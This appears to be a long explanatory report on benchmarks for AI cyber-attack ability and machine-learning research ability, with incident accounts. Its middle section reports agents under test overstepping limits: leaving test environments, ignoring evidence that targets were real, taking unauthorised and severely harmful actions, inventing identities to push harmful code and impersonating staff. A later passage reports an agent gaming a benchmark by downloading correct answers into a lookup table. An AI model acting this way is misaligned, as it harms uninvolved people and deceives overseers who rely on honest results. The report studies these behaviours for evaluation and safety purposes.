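In all three benchmarks, the model starts out knowing roughly what is wrong with the software. Attackers are often in that position after a company announces a flaw and before all of its customers have installed the patch. The benchmarks don't measure whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has reported.

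### Many steps in one attack

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, observed that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order and recover from their own mistakes. *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company designed a benchmark around that weakness. The designers start from real incidents, work out what the attackers decided and which conditions each decision depended on, and arrange the results as an attack tree, a map of the possible routes to a goal. They then build a new simulated network around the tree and keep it private so that no model can have memorised the solution. The networks include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who differ in how alert they are to deception.

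The benchmark has three levels: a single task, one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Developers publish the share of runs in which a model completes the whole scenario. The table lists the scores Epoch AI collected alongside the Cybench scores Anthropic and Meta published.

| Model | Cybench (%) | CyScenarioBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 65.4 | 0 |
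| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 29.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not published | 36.7 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are only five points apart on Cybench, but Mythos Preview completes CyScenarioBench runs almost twice as often.

Long attacks separate models that look alike on short tasks because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and one mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attacks. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. A four-point improvement on single steps more than doubles the success rate, so today's low scores on long scenarios could rise quickly. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which is why Irregular also records whether a model notices its errors and recovers.

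Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working company's network and staff, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse. The benchmark also does not yet fully cover several agents working together. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders largely cannot check how realistic they are.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. The agent starts somewhere on the network with an objective and has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. On the first two ranges, an agent's score was the average share of steps it completed. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview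 was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

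This is the strongest published result on a simulated network, and it answers one of the main objections to CTF tasks because the models found routes that the builders had not intended. The small number of runs is a minor weakness. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the real rate is probably higher. A more important limitation is that all the runs used the same network. They show that the models can reliably attack Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the models could attack.

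Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and warns that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do.

That warning is less comforting for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove their safeguards. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for network attacks, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. The NCSC responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

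GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate did not indicate that its successor would succeed in every completed run. Counting completed steps, as on the older ranges, would show how close a failing model came to succeeding.

### Real systems without a known solution

In June 2026, Irregular released a benchmark that replaces simulated networks with real products, including phones, routers, databases and common software components. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes each challenge as a combination of a system, a goal and a starting position. The goal might be to read protected data, and the starting position fixes the model's tools, information and budget. In most challenges, the model gets no hint about where a weakness might be, and the designers don't know either. The proof of success is a hidden value that only a successful attack reveals, like the flag in a CTF task.

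Failure is harder to interpret on Irregular's tests than on Cybench, where every task has a known solution. An agent that fails to break into a fully updated phone may have missed a vulnerability, or there may have been none to find. Irregular therefore gives separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real vulnerability without reaching the goal.

The difficulty of a challenge with no known solution can't be measured directly, so Irregular estimates it before the runs. The estimate draws on features such as how closely experts have already examined the software and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. Irregular then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and revises its estimates after the runs based on how models performed. This is somewhat circular, because the same runs help determine both how hard a challenge is and how capable the model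 is. Irregular tries to reduce the problem by having experts review the attacks and by drawing conclusions only from the whole set of challenges.

The difficulty also changes over time. Once someone publishes a flaw, models no longer have to discover it, and once the manufacturer repairs it, the attack stops working. Irregular therefore allows comparisons only between models tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Scores from June and September would not be comparable even if the challenges were identical, so FrontierCyber is poorly suited to measuring progress over several years.

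Irregular's first report describes models that reached some goals, made partial progress towards others and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Irregular is reporting to the affected companies. This is good evidence that the models can find real flaws, but the report gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the models find them or how the models compare.

### Mythos Preview in benchmarks and in use

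Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI treated these as separate abilities and found much stronger evidence for a leap in exploitation.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months). Both models were ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between them is less certain because the intervals overlap.

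Some early comparisons found no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to the review, some of these used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear once testers ran the released version on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

No public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities still left the best models room to improve, so Epoch AI used real-world data instead. It counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations among those that used Mythos Preview to secure their software under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

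The May count was about 3.6 times the 2025 average, but the new model may not account for all of that rise, because the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look as well as on their tools. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations would have seen the same rise if they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching with an older model and each dollar had turned up as many flaws as before. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

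Reports from individual users differ. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said it did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, received reports of one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

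Curl is a demanding but unusual test. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already, so there may have been little left for any model to find. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It also cites the start-up AISLE, which showed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. That evidence is weaker, because recognising a flaw already found by someone else is easier than finding one in a large program.

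Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. A model that can build a working attack can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. More accurate reports could matter a great deal to a small team of maintainers who have to read every one, even if the model found no more flaws than its predecessor.

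The benchmark results and the evidence from practice can therefore both be right even when they seem to conflict. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench hold the flaw constant and measure what the model does with it. In practice, the outcome also depends on the budget, the state of the code and the number of people available to check reports. A seven-month lead on the index does not mean defenders will find seven months' worth of extra vulnerabilities. Recorded vulnerabilities can also surge without a better model.

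### When a test reaches the outside world

Realistic tests use real software, let agents choose their own methods and sometimes connect them to the internet. In 2026, several organisations found that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the exercise. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response.

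*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that a Claude model gained access to real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website.

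According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have revealed the problem sooner. The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the error went unnoticed for about three months.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which the models misbehave when a connection is open by mistake could be far higher. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them it may never have had any.

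Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that the outside systems were part of the simulation. Good test environments contain realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be simulated, and the more convincing the simulation is, the harder it is for a model to recognise when it has left it.

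In September, Anthropic revised this judgement. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. Anthropic also studied the first three incidents more closely and found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. When researchers edited the record of one Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

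Anthropic also built an imitation of the faulty exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but the behaviour would have remained and the company might not have learned of it.

AISI's incident arose from internet access that it had given the models so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that this access was intentional, whereas the access in Anthropic's own tests was accidental. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, which AISI stopped on 28 July after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised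 actions in total aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

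Several features of the set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

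AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had introduced tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments, and was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The controls make the tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent that can reach only approved sites has fewer resources than a real attacker. This trade-off seems reasonable because it protects people who never agreed to take part.

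Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar incidents in October 2026, in which agents in an alignment test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not gain access to private data.

### Missing defenders and limited effort

Like Cybench, most of the newer tests have no active defender, so critics think they overstate the danger. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover only the basics and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He also said that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts.

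The 2026 incidents give this objection mixed support. An alert maintainer stopped the most serious attempt in AISI's test. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, even though the models had found no complex vulnerabilities. For organisations like these, a test without defenders may be fairly realistic.

Tests may instead understate the danger because they limit how much computing a model can use. AISI warned in July 2026 that people should always interpret a cyber result in light of its computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

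AISI's estimate of how fast models are improving is subject to such a limit. It is based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

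The February estimate allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, whereas most results from AISI's ranges in Epoch AI's index come from runs with 100 million. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving. If newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens, a fixed low limit will hide part of their progress.

Trials with people can also understate what a later attacker could do. RAND found that AI gave participants no statistically significant help with a set of hacking challenges, and they almost never solved the harder ones. RAND later gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, running versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. Both the models and the way they were used had changed,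 so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But an attacker clearly needs less skill when the agent does the work.

Both objections depend on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a model has a 29% chance of completing a particular attack, about the average for Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench. If nobody notices its failures and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would be cheap at around $50 each, the price of the fastest Zero Energy run. If a defender notices the first failure and closes the route, the chance stays at 29%. A score from single attempts therefore understates the danger to an organisation that doesn't monitor its network, and may overstate it for one that does.

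Few published tests can separate these cases. CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, but the published scores do not show how often those tools stopped a model. Irregular says it could extend FrontierCyber with challenges that require the model to reach its goal without setting off alarms. Defenders would learn more from scores on such challenges, with and without the alarms and at several budgets, than from another perfect score on a network without monitoring.

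## MLAgentBench and the testing of machine-learning experiments

Testing whether a model can do AI research requires no victim or hazardous knowledge, so researchers can give an agent a real machine-learning problem and measure how good its solution is. Huang and colleagues at Stanford built MLAgentBench around such problems in 2023. Later benchmarks used harder problems and compared agents with people. On MLE-bench, the most widely used of these, the best agents of late 2026 win a medal in about 70% of data-science competitions within a day.

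### A run from start to finish

The agent starts with a folder of files and a task description that gives the goal, the measure of performance and the format of the submission. For example, the task might be to improve the accuracy of the model in a training script and save its predictions for the test examples to a file. The folder usually contains training data, test data without the answers, and starter code that trains a simple model.

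The agent then works in a loop much like the one in Cybench. It can read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script, or declare that it has finished. On an image-classification task, it might run the starter code to measure the model's accuracy, change the network, train it again and compare the results. After each action, the software returns the output and saves a copy of the folder so researchers can retrace the run. The run ends when the agent submits its answer or runs out of actions or time. A scoring script that the agent can't see then calculates one number from the final contents of the folder. Because the agent edits and runs code, Huang and colleagues recommend keeping it inside a container.

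*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes the scaffold built for the first version. Before each action, the model had to write a reflection, an updated research plan, a fact check and a thought about the next step. The fact check was meant to catch results that the model had made up rather than measured. A research log summarised earlier steps, since the full history was often too long for the prompt.

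The log seemed to help on complex tasks but made agents worse at simple ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Claude 1 without the log did better than GPT-4 with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the log distracted the model, and found that agents with it tended to attempt bigger changes and get stuck debugging them.

### The 13 tasks

The 2023 version had 15 tasks. In two of them, the agent had to write research tools, such as a program for reviewing literature. These two tasks had no numerical score, and no run completed either. The other 13 fell into five groups.

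| Type | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Standard datasets | Classifying images (CIFAR-10), film reviews (IMDb) and scientific papers (ogbn-arxiv) |
| Introductory competitions | Predicting house prices; predicting the fate of passengers on a fictional spaceship |
| Recent competitions | Predicting the progression of Parkinson's disease; grading student essays; identifying sea animals; finding aircraft contrails in satellite images |
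| Current research | Training a model to carry out classic algorithms (CLRS); training a language model on only 10 million words (BabyLM) |
| Faster code | Speeding up text generation by the Llama 7B model; speeding up an image network written with slow loops |

The competitions come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The four recent ones had opened between two and ten months before the 2023 paper, and Huang and colleagues chose them to test agents on problems that were probably not in their training data.

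The tasks also differ in how much help the agent gets. For CIFAR-10 and ogbn-arxiv it receives a working model to improve, but for IMDb and house prices it has to write one from scratch. *FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark, objects that most of the tasks are single-file scripts, unlike the large codebases researchers usually work with. Some of the datasets are large, though. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), which tested a cheaper agent, left out the sea-animal and contrail tasks because the available computers couldn't handle the data.

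### What counts as success

MLAgentBench defines success as a final result more than 10% better than the starter code's average, but doesn't specify whether this means 10% of the starter code's score or 10 percentage points. Only the first reading works for every task, because percentage points have no meaning for errors in dollars or times in seconds. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which still used the benchmark, lists the measure for house prices as the average size of the error, and the code-speed tasks depend on running time.

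A relative threshold is much harder to reach from some starting points than from others. If the starter model is 50% accurate, the agent has to exceed 55%. If it is 90% accurate, the agent has to exceed 99%, and if it is more than about 91% accurate, success is impossible. The difficulty also depends on the measure used. A model with 90% accuracy has an error rate of 10%, so if the task were scored by error, the agent would only need to get the rate below 9%, which is an accuracy of just over 91%.

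Suppose the starter code for an invented task averages 60% accuracy, so a run has to exceed 66%, and an agent makes eight attempts.

| Run | What the agent did | Final accuracy (%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained the starter model for longer | 67 | Yes |
| 2 | Adjusted the learning rate | 66.5 | Yes |
| 3 | Swapped in a better-known network | 78 | Yes |
| 4 | Devised a new training method | 82 | Yes |
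| 5 | Adjusted several settings | 65.5 | No |
| 6 | Reached 75%, then spoiled the model with another change | 58 | No |
| 7 | Submitted the starter model unchanged | 60 | No |
| 8 | Produced no valid file | None | No |

The success rate is 50%. A run that succeeds by training for longer counts as much as one that succeeds by inventing a method, although only the invention would matter much to someone worried about automated research. Run 6 counts as a failure even though the agent had a good model partway through the run.

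Huang and colleagues also report the average improvement among runs with a valid submission, which is about 14% in this example. This average shows the size of the gains, but it excludes runs like the eighth, so it can overstate the performance of an agent that rarely makes a valid submission.

Huang and colleagues ran their GPT-4 agents eight times per task in 2023, so their results for individual tasks are rough. With four successes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 16% to 84%.

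### Old datasets and new ones

In 2023, the GPT-4 agent succeeded in almost 90% of its runs on ogbn-arxiv, but in only 0 to 30% on the recent competitions and BabyLM. The 2024 paper compared seven models, of which Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, at 37.5%. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on some recent competitions. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. However, the gap between old and new tasks raises a question that also applies to later benchmarks.

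Contamination is one explanation for the agents' better results on older datasets. These datasets appear in many papers and tutorials, so a model may remember what works on them without being able to solve an unfamiliar problem. But the newer tasks were also harder. BabyLM and CLRS were open research problems with no agreed best approach, and the recent competitions were more realistic than the introductory ones. Weak starter code may also have made some tasks easier to improve on. On ogbn-arxiv, the GPT-4 agent improved on the starter model by 48% on average, which suggests that the starter model was easy to beat.

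All three explanations predict better results on the old datasets, and 13 tasks are too few to separate them. A better experiment would keep the problems the same and make them harder to recognise. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) did this for a larger set of Kaggle competitions by rewriting every description to hide where it came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Its scores also did not correlate with how familiar its base model was with the competition pages and the winners' discussions.

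These results make difficulty the more likely explanation for the pattern in MLAgentBench, though they come from a different model and different tasks. Rewriting the description also leaves the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise the data. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset after seeing the first few.

### Medals as a human comparison

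Chan and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted a test with more tasks and a human baseline. They began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, excluded those run by the community, and selected 75 of the remaining 586 by hand. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding the time to train models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

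Agents get no starter model. They have 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per competition. They can check whether their submission has the right format, but not how well it scores. A program then compares the result with the final leaderboard of human teams and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal under Kaggle's rules. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

The standard for a medal varies by competition. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% when at least 1,000 teams took part, but only in the top 40% when there were fewer than 250. The human teams often had weeks or months, while the agents can use methods invented after the competition closed. For many competitions, Chan and colleagues also had to create a new test set because Kaggle never released the original. The medal rate therefore provides a looser comparison between agents and people than RE-Bench,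 in which experts and agents work on the same tasks under time limits.

### The effect of the scaffold

MLE-bench also showed how much the early results depended on the scaffold, the software around the model. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with MLAgentBench's scaffold, with a general-purpose one called OpenHands, and with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions.

| Scaffold for GPT-4o | Valid submissions (%) | Better than the median team (%) | Any medal (%) |
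|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| MLAgentBench | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

With GPT-4o as the model, AIDE won about eleven times as many medals as the MLAgentBench scaffold. The difference in valid submissions was much smaller, so the main problem was solution quality. Agents on the two general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had produced 500 versions. The MLAgentBench agent also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled up its memory. GPT-4o's low score with that scaffold was mostly due to poor elicitation.

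Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview on AIDE raised the medal rate from 8.7% to 16.9%, a smaller effect than changing the scaffold. Giving o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counting the best roughly doubled its rate, to 34.1%. Better hardware made little difference to GPT-4o, which did about as well with no GPU as with one. When it had two, the researchers found no attempt to use the second in the logs they inspected.

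### Scores in 2026

The best agents on the full set of 75 competitions now win medals about four times as often as o1-preview did with AIDE. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Pro² Agent* a medal rate of 70.7% within the usual 24 hours, which matches the best earlier result, and 76.0% within 48 hours. Most earlier agents search for better code by making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Pro² Agent first lists what might be limiting performance and which remedies might help, with a confidence level for each. It then tests one change at a time and updates the list.

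Other recent results use different rules. *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal on 54 of the 75 competitions (72%) in at least one of three runs, which is easier than reaching 72% in a single run. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists a leading score of 80.3% on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easier competitions. Its own system won medals in 40.9% of them starting from scratch, and in 77.3% when it could use skills saved during earlier phases of work. The higher figure isn't unfair, since people also learn from one project to the next, but it doesn't measure the same thing as a first attempt.

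Medals are also a blunt measure. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition in which 150 teams had perfect scores of 1.0. An agent that scored 0.99996 would finish ahead of 87.7% of the teams and win nothing. Researchers therefore increasingly report a percentile rank. For an entry in place R among N, it is

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1),

so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0.

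Agents can rank differently on medal rate and average percentile rank. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compared agents on a subset of 30 competitions. CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts, against 72.2% for the best version of AIRA2. But AIRA2 had a higher average percentile rank, 81.5 against 72.7, and more than twice as many gold medals. AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one, so AIRA2 could try many more solutions in the same 24 hours.

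Many of these competitions have public solutions, which are more likely to be in the training data of current models than in GPT-4o's. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search may simply give a model more chances to recall a winning approach. Tests on GPT-4o found no sign of contamination, but those results may not hold for models trained two years later.

### Problems that need new methods

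A Kaggle competition rarely requires a new idea. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, looked for problems that do, and chose seven competitions held at machine-learning conferences. The problems include merging language models, forecasting rainfall from satellite data and machine unlearning. The score measures how much of the gap between the organisers' baseline and the best human entry the agent closes:

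score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline).

The best of five models, an experimental version of Gemini, closed 9.3% of the gap on average, even counting only the best of its eight attempts at each problem. Most of that came from rainfall forecasting, where it closed 43.1%. Its average on the other six problems was under 4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on several problems but finished last overall, at −5.2%, because one solution, for machine unlearning, was far worse than the baseline.

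Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues then gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and the best competition entries. Its score fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, so a lack of good ideas was not the only obstacle. The agent also struggled to turn ideas into working code. These experiments used the MLAgentBench scaffold, which had done badly on MLE-bench, so the 9.3% result may understate what even those models could do, and it is certainly a poor guide to the models of 2026.

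*AIRS-Bench* takes its problems from published research. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, selected 20 tasks from 17 papers, on subjects including mathematics, molecules and time series. The agent gets the problem, the data and the measure of performance, but no starter code. Its score depends on how far it remains from a perfect result. For a task measured by accuracy s, with a perfect score of 1, the first step is

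φ(s) = −log₁₀(1 − s).

The program then rescales φ so that the worst result from any agent becomes 0 and the best published result becomes 1. Suppose the worst accuracy is 50%, the best published accuracy is 95%, and an agent reaches 90%. On a linear scale the agent would score 0.89, but here it scores only 0.70 because it makes twice as many errors as the published method. The logarithm gives proper weight to the last few points, which are usually the hardest to gain. But because the worst observed result sets the zero, one terrible run can raise the score of every agent that falls short of the published result.

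Agents scored an average of 24.1% across 14 combinations of model and scaffold, and beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks. Lupidi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is far from saturated. However, the models they tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open-weight models, but none of the leading models of early 2026.

A month later, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported that AIRA2 had beaten the published results on 11 of the 20 tasks, using eight GPUs for about 72 hours instead of one for 24. When they read the agent's code, they found that only six of the 11 successes were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the correct answers from the internet and put them in a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. In other cases, it had used models that were probably trained on the test material.

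Six clean results are still impressive. On one molecular property, the agent's error was 29% lower than the published method's. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the techniques, such as combining the predictions of several models, as typical of Kaggle rather than fundamental advances. An agent can therefore beat a published result by applying known methods more thoroughly, which makes such a result weaker evidence of research ability than it sounds.

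### From engineering to automated research

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues explicitly connected their benchmark, MLE-bench, with risk. They built it partly to understand how automated engineers might accelerate AI research, and proposed it as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI used 30 of the competitions in its GPT-5 system card, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues.

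Chan and colleagues also wrote that a model able to solve "a large fraction of MLE-bench" could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now meet that standard on any reasonable reading, so their scores should be taken seriously as evidence of engineering skill. But Kaggle competitions provide a clear question, clean data and an agreed measure of success, which, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, AI researchers often have to work out for themselves.

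Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to test invention separately from engineering. In each of 140 tasks, the agent may change only one part of a system, such as the network design or training objective, and the new method must work in several settings. The agent sees the code for at least three strong human methods. The best human methods averaged 42.6 on the benchmark's scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 by its final submission. Experts who reviewed the submissions found that agents mostly recombined the methods they had seen and presented the result as new.

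Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find tuning easier than invention, but the difference was clearer for the weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well whether the prompt called for a new method or for the best possible engineering. Agents were also limited to only 20 actions and three tests per task, and a human researcher would struggle to develop a new method under those limits.

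Another of their experiments tested research judgement more directly. On five tasks about training language models, agents could divide a fixed computing budget among trial runs of different sizes, as a researcher would. Most did worse than when the size of each trial was fixed in advance, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Five tasks is a small sample, but choosing which experiments to run is central to research at a large laboratory, where a single training run can be very expensive. Neither MLAgentBench nor MLE-bench scores this skill separately.

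Agents don't need this judgement to speed up research, because people can supply it. Suppose that writing code and running experiments takes 60% of a project's time and agents reduce that to almost nothing. The other 40% would remain, so the project would finish about 2.5 times as fast. Making the agents better engineers could not raise that figure further. Larger gains would require automating the choice of problems and experiments, or using the agents to try many more ideas at once.

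## RE-Bench and the comparison with human researchers

RE-Bench compares agents with people more directly than MLE-bench does. METR gave human experts eight hours on each of seven research-engineering problems, and gives agents the same problems and tools. In early 2025, models rarely matched the average expert, but a year later Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nearly every run.

### Seven problems

Each problem comes with instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. The descriptions in the table follow Kwa and colleagues. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better.

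| Problem | What the solver has to do | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a particular calculation on a graphics processor | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
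| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger one | Loss of the chosen design plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Win rate against two other versions, with another model as judge |
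| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Percentage of 175 problems solved |

The problems are open-ended because there is usually a faster script or a better model to find, but the solver never has to choose what to work on or define success. The scaling-law problem comes closest to the research judgement that Lyu and colleagues tested. The solver has to plan a training run more than 50 times larger than any they are allowed to carry out, so they need to pick informative small experiments and then commit to an answer.

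The experts were contractors from the pool METR uses for its other tests, skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. METR told them to get the best score they could in eight hours. They could use AI tools, which METR usually forbids, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the experts' scores.

### From a measurement to a score

Seconds, losses and win rates have no common unit, so RE-Bench converts them to a scale on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. If m is the solver's measurement, the conversion is

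score = (m − m_start) / (m_reference − m_start).

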